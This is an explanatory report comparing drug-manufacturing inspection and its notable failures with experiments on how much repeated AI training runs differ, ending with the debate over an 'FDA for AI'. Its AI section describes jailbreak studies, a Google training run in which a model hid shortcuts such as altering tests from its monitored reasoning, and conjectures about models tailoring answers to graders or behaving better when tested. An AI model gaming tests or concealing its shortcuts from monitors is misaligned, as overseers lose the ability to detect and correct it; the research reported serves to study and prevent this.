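Ball also reports that Indian factories inspected with advance notice are linked to more serious adverse events than similar American factories inspected without it. This comparison is much weaker evidence about the effect of notice, because the two groups also differ by country, and the researchers already had evidence that country matters.

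In May 2025, without waiting for the evaluation, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that the unannounced share of inspections by the agency's India office rose from 47% of 139 in fiscal year 2025 to 87% of 76 in the part of fiscal year 2026 they cover. For the China office, it rose from 19% of 192 to 61% of 114. These percentages imply about 65 unannounced inspections in India in the first period and 66 in the second, so most of the rise in India's share came from doing fewer announced inspections. In China, the number of unannounced inspections roughly doubled, from about 36 to 70. An FDA official later confirmed that the agency had made more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections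 in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

### How often the FDA inspects

GAO's 2024 report has the most recent full breakdown by country. The last column divides the number of inspections in fiscal year 2023 by the number of factories, though the FDA may visit one factory twice and skip another for years.

| Location | Inspections, 2019 | Inspections, 2023 | Factories, January 2024 | Inspections per 100 factories |
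|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 305 | 212 | 592 | 36 |
| China | 167 | 90 | 487 | 18 |
| Other foreign countries | 505 | 319 | 1,684 | 19 |
| United States | 694 | 444 | 1,980 | 22 |
| Total | 1,671 | 1,065 | 4,743 | 22 |

Total inspections fell by 36%. The count leaves out factories for which the FDA accepted a European report instead of visiting, so the drop somewhat overstates the loss of oversight. The agency blames a shortage of investigators. Its general pool, which does most foreign inspections, has about 230 positions. Between October 2021 and June 2024 the FDA hired 105 people into that pool and lost the same number, and the vacancy rate rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16%. Four of its seven drug investigator posts in India were empty, as were seven of nine in China. MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025) cites GAO's finding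 that about a third of the investigators lacked the experience to inspect abroad independently.

FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* reports that inspections rose again in fiscal year 2024 but stayed well below their pre-pandemic level. GAO had recommended a plan to reduce the travel and workload that drive investigators away. The FDA wrote in March 2026 that it was filling posts and looking for ways to reduce the burden, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

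Harm to patients from the drop in inspections is harder to establish. Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, describes an analysis by Emily Cuddy and colleagues of inspections and their results from 2012 to 2022, which raised that possibility. The share of FDA inspections with the worst classification rose from 13% in fiscal year 2019 to 30% in 2021, but during the pandemic the FDA mostly visited factories it already had reason to worry about. The number of such results fell from roughly 217 to 110 because the FDA made so few inspections. By 2023, when routine visits had resumed, the share was back near its old level.

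There is better evidence that inspection results contain useful information. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) describes a study, led by Ball, of 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 medical device plants. Bad inspection results predicted later recalls, but the prediction became unreliable when the same investigator kept returning to a plant, which led to calls for rotating investigators. However, companies have some discretion over recalls, and findings about devices may not apply to drugs.

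Gies Business' *Study* (2025) describes research by Iris Wang and Gopesh Anand that found an association between unfavourable inspections and fewer later drug shortages. This is reassuring about supply, because strict inspection could cause shortages if factories stop production to fix problems. However, shortages do not measure the quality of medicines.

### No evidence on PIC/S membership

There appears to be no published study of whether drug quality improves after a country joins PIC/S or signs a mutual recognition agreement. *Key elements and theoretical logic of application of PIC/S standards*, a paper about China, reviews two groups of studies, one on how to join PIC/S and one comparing national GMP texts with the PIC/S guide. Scholars in the first group reasonably expect membership to improve drug production.

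Because countries joined in different years, a researcher could compare the quality of each country's drugs before and after it joined, using countries that had not yet joined as a control. The main obstacle is that an applicant might have made many of the same reforms without joining. A country's patients also take drugs made elsewhere. The researcher would also need to measure quality the same way in every country over many years, which would mean buying and testing a great many tablets.

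Without such a study, the main evidence on how the system performs comes from its failures. The four below involve different weaknesses.

### Ranbaxy and false records

In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager at Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug companies, began checking data that the company had sent to regulators. He found that colleagues had invented much of it. He resigned and in August 2005 wrote to the FDA. Its inspectors visited two of the company's Indian factories early in 2006, and in September 2008 the agency stopped imports of about 30 drugs from them. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Pharmaceutical Engineering's *Lapses in Global GMP Compliance & Enforcement Impact on Finished Pharma Products* calls this the largest penalty a generic drug company had paid up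 to then.

Some of the false records concerned stability tests, in which a laboratory might test stored samples after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy gave the FDA test dates that fit such a schedule, but its staff had tested some samples weeks or months late and had done tests meant to be months apart within a few days of each other. Some samples had been kept in a refrigerator, where drugs usually last longer than under the prescribed conditions.

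Nobody knows how many patients the drugs harmed, if any. A court didn't need to know, because breaching GMP was enough to make the drugs legally adulterated. But falsifying stability data also removes the evidence of whether a drug was good.

GMP already required honest records, and regulators added advice on checking them. Britain published guidance on data integrity in March 2015, the FDA finished its own in 2018, and PIC/S followed in 2021. Inspectors now spend more time on the computer logs that show who deleted or repeated a test. FDA warning letters involving data integrity rose from 6 in 2013 to 10 in 2014 and 12 in the first ten months of 2015. Some of that increase may reflect closer inspection rather than more violations.

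### Heparin and a test that could not see the adulterant

Heparin, a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines, prevents clots during surgery and kidney dialysis. In November 2007, children on dialysis at a hospital in St Louis began to have sudden allergic-type reactions. The hospital alerted the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in January 2008. The agency's investigators found that all the clinics with reactions used Baxter's heparin, compared with about 4% of the clinics without them (Blossom et al., 2008). Baxter began recalling its heparin that January.

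By March, chemists had identified a contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Manufacturers can make it cheaply from animal cartilage, and it made up as much as a third of the supposed heparin in some batches. The active ingredient had come from China. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths in patients with such reactions but could not establish how many the contaminant caused.

The official potency test measured how well a sample slowed the clotting of blood plasma. The contaminant also slows clotting, so adulterated heparin passed. The substitution looked deliberate because the substance had apparently been chosen to pass the test, but no court has convicted anyone for it. A factory could have followed its procedures from the moment the raw heparin arrived and still have sold a toxic drug.

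In June 2008 the US Pharmacopeia added two tests to its heparin standard, which it tightened again in 2009. One of the tests, nuclear magnetic resonance, reveals a molecule's structure and so can detect substances that merely behave like heparin. In 2012 Congress extended the legal definition of GMP to include managing the risks of raw materials.

The FDA had also never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied Baxter, because staff had confused its name with that of another plant. An inspection might have revealed weak control of suppliers, but probably not the contaminant, because the official test would not have detected it.

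### Valsartan and a change nobody questioned enough

Valsartan is a common drug for high blood pressure. In November 2011 Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that makes the active ingredient, approved a new process to increase yield and lower costs. The process used the solvent dimethylformamide, which can break down into dimethylamine. Dimethylamine reacts with nitrous acid, present at a later step, to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. The FDA pointed out in a warning letter seven years later that the company had not considered this possibility.

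Batch after batch met the specification, which did not cover NDMA. Validation could confirm only that the process met that specification. In June 2018 a customer complained about an unexplained peak in the results of a test for leftover solvents. The company traced the peak to NDMA, and recalls began in Europe and the United States in July.

The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest valsartan dose from the affected batches every day for four years, there would be one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes. Pottegård and colleagues (2018) followed 5,150 Danish patients who had taken valsartan and found no marked short-term increase in overall cancer among those exposed to the contaminant NDMA, though they could not rule out a small or delayed effect. Doctors would almost certainly never have noticed so small a risk in their own patients, so discovering the contamination depended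 on somebody asking about a peak in a laboratory test result.

The recalls went on for months as regulators found related problems elsewhere. In November 2018 Taiwan ordered the recall of blood-pressure tablets made by a local company, the third such recall in a few months, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Taiwan's inspectorate was already a member of PIC/S.

Regulators set limits for nitrosamines, the group of chemicals that includes NDMA, and asked manufacturers to review all their products for them. Before 2018, companies had a general duty to assess the effects of a process change, and European guidance in force since 2007 already identified nitroso compounds as unusually potent. But the rules did not specifically require companies to look for nitrosamines in a process like this one.

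### Diethylene glycol and rules that factories ignored

Makers of children's syrups dissolve the medicine in a sweet, thick liquid such as glycerin or propylene glycol. Diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent, looks and tastes similar and costs less, but it destroys the kidneys. It killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, which led Congress to pass a 1938 law requiring companies to show their drugs were safe before selling them.

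In the summer of 2022 doctors in the Gambia noticed that young children were dying of kidney failure after taking syrups for coughs and fevers. At least 66 died. Laboratories abroad found the poisons diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol in four Indian products, and the WHO issued a worldwide alert on 5 October. The manufacturer denied responsibility, and India's government said that its own tests found no contamination. More than 200 children died in Indonesia that year from syrups made locally. In Uzbekistan a court later convicted 23 people over the deaths of 68 children who had taken another Indian product.

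In 2007, after deaths in Panama, the FDA advised manufacturers to test every lot of glycerin for diethylene glycol, which the US Pharmacopeia limits to 0.1%. In Indonesia, dealers sold industrial chemicals labeled as propylene glycol. An ordinary laboratory could have identified them in an afternoon, but prosecutors said that one manufacturer had relied on the supplier's certificates without testing the ingredient itself.

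Indonesia had belonged to PIC/S since 2012. The disaster shows that an inspectorate can pass the scheme's assessment in a country where a factory skips one of the most basic tests in the guide, though a single case can't show that membership does no good.

The WHO has since published a method that poorer laboratories can use to test finished syrups. From June 2023, India required government-approved laboratories to test cough syrups before export, but this rule did not cover syrups sold within India. In the autumn of 2025, more than 20 Indian children died after taking a syrup made in Tamil Nadu for the domestic market. A sample contained 48.6% diethylene glycol.

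Enforcement on this scale requires many inspectors. An article in Pharmaceutical Engineering cites India's drug controller, who said in 2014 that the country's 1,500 inspectors were 7.5% of the number it needed, which implies a need for 20,000. But rich countries also fail to enforce their rules. The same article describes the New England Compounding Center, whose contaminated injections caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis in 2012 that killed 64 Americans. Federal and state regulators had seen clear signs that the company was breaking the rules but had not acted decisively.

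### What a better text could have prevented

Each of the four cases had more than one cause, so the classification below is a judgement about which mattered most.

| Failure | Main cause | Contributing cause | Could a better text have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy | False records | Slow enforcement | No |
| Heparin | Unmeasured attribute | Probable fraud; no FDA inspection of the supplier | Possibly, by requiring a broader test |
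| Valsartan | Misjudged change | Unmeasured attribute | Possibly, by naming the hazard |
| Diethylene glycol | Weak enforcement | Mislabelled ingredients | Hardly |

The rules already prohibited what Ranbaxy's staff did, and adding a rule that required compliance with the others would not have stopped them. More detailed guidance has probably made forgery harder to hide, but it works by helping inspectors know where to look, so it depends on inspections taking place. The syrup makers also broke rules that everyone in the trade could have known. Better wording might have helped a little, for example by removing any doubt about who had to test the drums.

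The heparin and valsartan cases are more encouraging for people who write rules. A requirement for nuclear magnetic resonance testing would have exposed the adulterated heparin, and a clause on nitrosamines would have made Zhejiang Huahai's chemists consider these impurities in 2011. But regulators learned from the failures themselves that they needed these rules. The official heparin test was also public, so a forger could design a substance to pass it. If regulators add a test for each known adulterant, a forger can switch to another one. A test that reveals a molecule's whole structure is harder to cheat because its designers don't have to guess the next adulterant.

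### Why disasters cannot give a failure rate

A list of scandals can't show how often an inspected process yields a bad medicine, because it leaves out the bad batches nobody noticed and doesn't count the good ones. Nor can the reports of known failures show what share of failures investigators catch. Four serious failures uncovered in 20 years would imply a total of about five if investigators catch 80% of them, but 400 if they catch 1%.

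Investigators also catch some failures more easily than others. Contaminated heparin caused reactions within minutes, in clinics where nurses could see them, and the syrups killed small children in clusters. A blood-pressure tablet that is 20% too weak might cause a few extra strokes among people already at risk, and no doctor would suspect the factory. Valsartan had been contaminated for years before anyone found out. Case reports therefore over-represent sudden and unusual harm, and they don't cover disasters that inspections prevented.

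Inspection results don't supply the missing rate either, because a breach of GMP doesn't necessarily mean a bad tablet and the FDA chooses many of its visits because it expects trouble. The direct way to measure quality is to buy drugs from ordinary suppliers and test them. Until now the FDA has tested only periodic samples. In November 2026 it announced that it would test more drugs, bought from pharmacies and wholesalers, and post the results on its website, according to *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026). The agency did not say how many drugs it would test, and a spokesperson did not answer questions about how it would select them.

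How the FDA chooses which drugs to test will determine what anyone can learn from the results. If it tests randomly chosen products, a long run of passes would put a low upper bound on the failure rate, at least for the defects the tests can detect. If it concentrates on drugs that doctors have complained about, it will probably find more bad ones and protect more patients per test, but the results won't give a failure rate for the whole drug supply.

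## Experiments on how much repeated AI training runs differ

AI researchers can rerun a training procedure, at least on a small model, and measure how much the results differ, whereas nobody can rerun a drug factory's last ten years to see how often its process would have failed. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether following a fixed procedure makes a good model likely.

A model's test score can vary for several reasons. Training twice with the same procedure but different random seeds produces two different models. A single model can also answer the same question differently each time, because most products choose each word partly at random. A small change to the training procedure, deliberate or accidental, can change what the model learns. Asking more questions reduces the noise from random answers, but measuring how much training runs differ requires more runs.

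### Repeating pre-training

Pre-training is expensive, so researchers have mostly repeated it on small models. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues carried out 45 new pre-training runs, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). An existing run at each size brought the total to ten per size. Runs of the same size differed only in their seed, which determined the starting weights and how the software shuffled and grouped the training documents.

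Models of the same size had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, where the training error had suddenly jumped. Two outliers in ten would be an alarming rate in a factory, but ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%.

Individual answers were much less stable. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four options, where chance gives roughly 25% agreement, this means that two models pick the same answer about 62% of the time. They can therefore earn the same score while getting different questions wrong.

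Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined five seeds at each model size from the same collection. At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). The researchers measured how much two models' probabilities, *p* and *q*, differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens and is zero only if the models agree exactly.

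The models hardly changed for the first 16 training steps, then converged sharply until about step 256 as they all learned which words are common. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context and moved apart, although each was getting better at predicting text. After that the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. Finished models agreed well on common words, but on rare words they differed more than they had before any training.

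### Five seeds and a harmfulness score

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, started with two models that, unlike those above, had learned to refuse some requests: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with 1 billion parameters, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3, with 7 billion. They fine-tuned each model, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller dataset, as a business might do to adapt a model to its own needs. The data consisted of ordinary questions and answers. For each combination of model and dataset, they repeated the training with five seeds, then gave every resulting model 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of those requests that the model fulfilled.

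Fine-tuning raised the score in every case, even though the data contained nothing harmful. The size of the increase depended on the seed. Scores varied most among Llama models trained on four passes through the Dolly dataset, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

A drug manufacturer would summarise this spread with the capability index, Cpk, which is the distance from the average to the nearest limit divided by three standard deviations. In samples of five from a bell curve, the range averages 2.33 standard deviations, so a range of 0.09 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.039. For a Cpk of 1.33, the average must be four standard deviations, or about 0.155, inside the limit. If a rule allowed a model to fulfil at most 20% of these requests, the average run could therefore fulfil at most about 4.5%.

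Five runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.02 to 0.11, so the necessary margin could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.42. The spread among these runs was also the widest that Fraser and colleagues found, so a typical one would be narrower. Some of the spread came from randomness in the answers, but with 440 requests, that can account for a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, or roughly a quarter of the variance. Training would still account for a standard deviation of at least 0.033.

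More seriously, the figure can't simply be applied to a safe model. A bell curve centred on 4.5% with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points would put about one run in eight below zero, which is impossible, so the distribution must change shape as harmfulness falls. The study also tested ordinary fine-tuning, which weakens safety training, rather than a procedure for making a model safe. The calculation therefore demonstrates a method but does not estimate how consistent safety training is.

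### Repeating safety training itself

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that estimate. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in wording designed to get past a model's safety training. The researchers took 75 public models with 1 billion parameters each, pre-trained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. They made two versions of each model by running the same safety training with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

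The choice of pre-training data accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall rate at which models failed to refuse, the particular pre-training run for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. The intervals around these shares are wide, but on the central estimates about half of the variance came from chance in training. When one model's rate was used to estimate the average for its pre-training data, the standard error was 3.44 percentage points. Averaging over three pre-training runs reduced this to 1.99 points. A researcher who compared two pre-training datasets using one model from each would have ranked them wrongly 23% of the time.

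Chance mattered even more to which prompts worked.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failures across prompts | Prompts that nearly always work on one and also on the other | How often a 10–20 point lead between attacks reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and pre-training run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Two models from the same pre-training run had almost the same weaknesses, even after separate safety training. Two runs on the same data differed nearly as much as two runs on different data. The same style of attack was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pre-training run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. A model's failures on 50 random prompts were enough to identify its pre-training run from 75 candidates 98% of the time.

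Chang and colleagues also pre-trained one model twice more from its original seed. The three models didn't have exactly the same weaknesses. Their failures correlated at only 0.844, not much above the figure for new seeds. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences grow over billions of calculations, so recording the seed isn't enough to reproduce a model.

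The absolute failure rates are less reliable than the comparisons. The software that judged the answers missed many refusals, and checking a sample by hand lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them, models from the same pre-training run still resembled each other more than models from different runs did. The pattern also held with different safety data.

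Research on other behaviour also points to pre-training as a source of variation. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 billion and 11 billion parameters, using three seeds. The seeds added a little variation, but models with the same pre-training resembled one another more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Repeating only post-training therefore probably misses much of the variation in the whole process.

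The training method can also affect consistency. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports results from three random seeds for each combination of three models and five post-training sequences, using data with different mixtures of political views. The typical standard deviation between seeds in the models' agreement with Democratic positions ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, generally made the outcome less sensitive to the seed.

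### When the noise is larger than the effect

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, discovered by accident how much this variation can mislead a developer. They were training models to reason in Greek, each with 21 to 36 billion parameters but using only about 4 billion for any one token. When accuracy did not improve, they spent weeks building five more training datasets. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every difference between datasets they had been trying to explain.

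Each model always gave its most probable answer, so the spread came from training. The usual error bar, which reflects the sampling error from using only 1,000 questions, was ±3.4 points. The researchers conclude that variation between runs was about twice as large. Most published comparisons report one run and the sampling error.

The same arithmetic determines how many runs a fair comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 2 × (3.24 × *s* ÷ *d*)² runs of each version, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs, here 4.4 points. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than Kirouane and Petrocheilos had the resources to do.

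Three runs give only a rough value for *s*, and these results look more like two normal runs and a bad one than like even scatter. In the bad run, 41% of answers did not follow the requested format, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and the logic score dropped by about 20 points. But all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek. The same procedure can evidently produce one property every time and another only most of the time, so a measurement of consistency applies only to the property measured.

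### Different answers from one model

A model with fixed weights can still be inconsistent. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba and Google, using 20 sampling settings (five seeds at each of four temperatures). Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. The seeds fix only the random choices made while the model writes, not those made during training.

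Another model, acting as judge, sorted each response into refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across the 20 settings, the classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model tested. These figures overstate how often responses varied on something dangerous, because some changes were only between refusing and giving limited information with warnings, and many of the least stable prompts asked for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. The rate also depended on the judge, with one finding changes on 32% of prompts for Meta's model and another on 27%.

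A model should always choose its most probable word at temperature 0, but the verdict still changed for 9.5% of prompts, probably because of the same rounding differences that affect training. At temperature 1 it changed for 19.6%. Suzuki's results suggest that a developer can remove the variation at temperature 0 by accepting slower processing.

Larsen calculates that a single answer matches the majority verdict from all 20 answers for 92.4% of prompts, and that three answers match it for 95%. He recommends using at least three. Doing so would make benchmark scores more repeatable, but a majority verdict is a lenient standard for safety. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the majority verdict is refusal, but someone who sends the request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

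### Small changes to the recipe

Companies change their training recipes constantly, and a change that looks harmless can matter. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and others on copies of a model that differed only in the last 1% of their pre-training data. After identical post-training, the copies differed in their refusals. Fraser and colleagues changed only who wrote the answers in their fine-tuning data, so an inspector who read only the questions would have seen no difference. Fine-tuning on human answers made the Llama model less safe, but this loss of safety almost disappeared when they used answers the model had written itself.

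The best-documented case comes from Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as altering a test so that faulty software passes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this reasoning as well. The run was small and was not part of any production model, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

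Over the course of training, features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, while open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty worked. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

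In a comparable run whose reasoning was hidden from the penalty, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing them, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because one run of each kind can't show how much the figures would vary between seeds. Google cites the case to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

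The mistake resembles the valsartan case, in which a company changed a solvent and the drug kept passing tests that did not cover the new impurity. Here the change also made the test itself less reliable. The model's reasoning had been useful as a test because training did not reward hiding anything in it, and the penalty introduced such a reward.

### Predicting what training will reinforce

Google found the effect by looking back at a finished run. A theory that predicted such effects would let developers rule out some recipes before using them. The cases above involve reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Biologists have a tool for a similar problem, the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form,

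change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w*

For a language model, *z* indicates whether an answer has the trait, *w* is how strongly training reinforces that answer, and Cov is their covariance. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to receive more reinforcement, which can happen even if the reward isn't defined in terms of the trait.

A hypothetical example shows how a penalty could produce Google's pattern. Suppose training penalises only the shortcuts a model mentions, and each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reinforcement.

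| Kind of answer | Reinforcement | Share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 | 40% | 33% | 26% |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 10% | 17% | 26% |

For silent shortcuts, the initial covariance is 0.04 and the average reinforcement is 0.6, so the equation gives a rise of about 7 percentage points in the first round, which matches the table. After two rounds, mentions of shortcuts have fallen by a third, while shortcuts overall have become slightly more common.

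*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first tests this idea on a toy system in which the reward depends only on the quality of an action. A second trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when it was negatively correlated. The trait could not change if no action displayed it. The paper then uses the equation to track traits in small language models during reinforcement learning.

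Tracking a trait is easier than forecasting it, because the covariance comes from the model's current answers and changes as the model does. A developer therefore can't work out the end of a run from its first step, but can still use the equation to decide what to watch for. If training covers many kinds of task, a habit that earns reward in all of them has a larger overall covariance than a trick that earns reward in only one, and may spread. Working out what the grader rewards could be such a habit, so a developer who added variety to make a model more robust might also encourage it to tailor its answers to the grader. This is a conjecture, and testing it properly would take many repeated runs.

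### What small models can't establish

No published study appears to have measured how much the seed of safety post-training changes a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The largest models that Chang and colleagues tested had 1 billion parameters, a size they chose because of cost. They cite a project that pre-trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 hours of processing on a single high-end chip. No company would repeat frontier pre-training ten times to estimate a standard deviation. Repeating post-training is cheaper, and companies may have done so privately.

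Some evidence suggests that larger models vary less. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models converged more, though their largest had only 410 million parameters. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on programming tasks with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of the pass rate was 0.7 to 1 percentage point for 7-billion-parameter models and half a point or less for 32-billion-parameter models. But the 32-billion-parameter models varied more in how they failed than in how often they passed, with standard deviations as high as 3.3 points.

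Other evidence doesn't fit a simple trend. The two failed runs in *PolyPythias* were at the largest model size. In the jailbreak experiments, sharing a pre-training run raised the correlation between two models' failures by 0.20 at 150 million parameters, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at 1 billion. This decline is too small and uneven to extrapolate. *SD-Search* (2026), which compares five seeds on a 3-billion-parameter model, finds that training on example answers gives slightly more consistent results than reinforcement learning. Frontier developers have been doing more reinforcement learning, which might increase variation even as larger model size reduces it.

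Small models also can't show some of the behaviour that worries people most. A model with 1 billion parameters is unlikely to work out that it is being tested and behave better during the test, so repeating its training can't show how consistently a procedure prevents this. And researchers report all their runs, whereas a company keeps adjusting and testing until a model meets its specification. The released model may therefore be better than a typical run, or only better at the tests the company used to select it.

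### Whether averages hide rare behaviour

In these experiments, models with the same average accuracy disagreed on more than a third of their answers, and models that had learned common words equally well differed on rare ones. Both findings suggest that training determines what a model does often much more consistently than what it does rarely, though neither is about dangerous behaviour.

According to the Price equation, repeated runs can differ partly because training can't reinforce a behaviour until the model tries it. If a profitable but dangerous trick appears in one answer out of 10,000, a run that samples 5,000 answers on the relevant tasks has about a 39% chance of coming across it, so some runs would start to reinforce the trick and others would never find it. None of these studies has tested this in a safety-trained model, and the trick may be rarer or more common than one in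 10,000.

If runs of the same recipe can differ in this way, asking one model more questions won't show how the others behave. If nine of ten runs are harmless and the tenth produces a model that does something dangerous in one conversation out of 1,000, the average rate is one in 10,000, which describes none of the ten models. An evaluator who examines one run at random has a 90% chance of choosing a harmless one, and could ask that model a million questions without learning anything about the dangerous one. As with drug batches, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs go wrong takes 59 clean runs. No experiment described here repeated one recipe more than ten times, and ten clean runs would leave an upper bound of 26% on the share that go wrong.

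Common weaknesses carry over between runs much better. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another from a separate pre-training run on the same data. The prompts worked only about 7% less often on the second model. Testing a single run can therefore reveal a recipe's broad weaknesses, but it poorly predicts which exact prompts will defeat the next model. A company can test whether the model it is about to release is safe without doing other runs. It needs them only if it claims that its procedure will make the next model safe too.

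## Arguments for and against applying these concepts to AI training

No government regulates AI training the way it regulates drug factories, so nobody can measure how well such regulation would work. The evidence consists of comparisons between the two industries, most of which concern the approval of new drugs rather than manufacturing.

### The debate about an "FDA for AI"

Under approval regulation, a company must test its product and may not sell it until a regulator has accepted the results. In 2023 the academic Gary Marcus proposed this for AI at a US congressional hearing. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) considers why the system works for drugs. A drug regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule, and the company behind it. Scientists know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. The regulator can see that trials are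 taking place, and it is hard to sell a drug in secret because insurers want to know what they are paying for.

AI meets few of these conditions so far. Anyone who fine-tunes a model or builds new software around it can change its risks, so it is unclear when a new product begins. Developers also disclose little about their models. Carpenter and Ezell think the main obstacles are enforcing the rules and, perhaps more important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't think either obstacle is permanent, because drug approval took most of a century to develop. Inspection can begin before an approval system exists. A 1906 American law let the government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them, but the government could not veto new drugs until the 1930s.

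In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) was more optimistic and designed a detailed scheme, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its application would describe the data, the design, the training schedule, the expected capabilities, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. During training, the regulator would draw up a list of requirements and the developer would plan a test for each. Afterwards the developer would run the tests, the regulator would repeat a sample, and the model could go on sale under stated conditions. Salvador graded 12 practical obstacles and called five "deep", including secret use of a model inside the developer, listing everything a safe model must do, and proving that a model does it.

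Later writers questioned what the government should regulate and whether it could act fast enough. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses, which is closer to inspecting a drug manufacturer than to approving a drug. (Dean Ball, a policy writer, is not the Ball who studied generic drugs.) *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concluded that an American approval system would probably survive in court if Congress authorised it, but that agencies might write rules too slowly for AI.

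By July 2026, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) was arguing that the United States already had an FDA for AI in practice. A White House order had set up a supposedly voluntary evaluation process. Anthropic's Claude Fable had returned with new restrictions after weeks off the market, and OpenAI had delayed a model, reportedly at the government's request. The Cato Institute objected that nobody knew what had made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough, and it feared that officials would punish companies they disliked. Both objections apply more strongly to unwritten discretion than to a published standard, although a standard that relied on words like "appropriate" would also leave officials some discretion.

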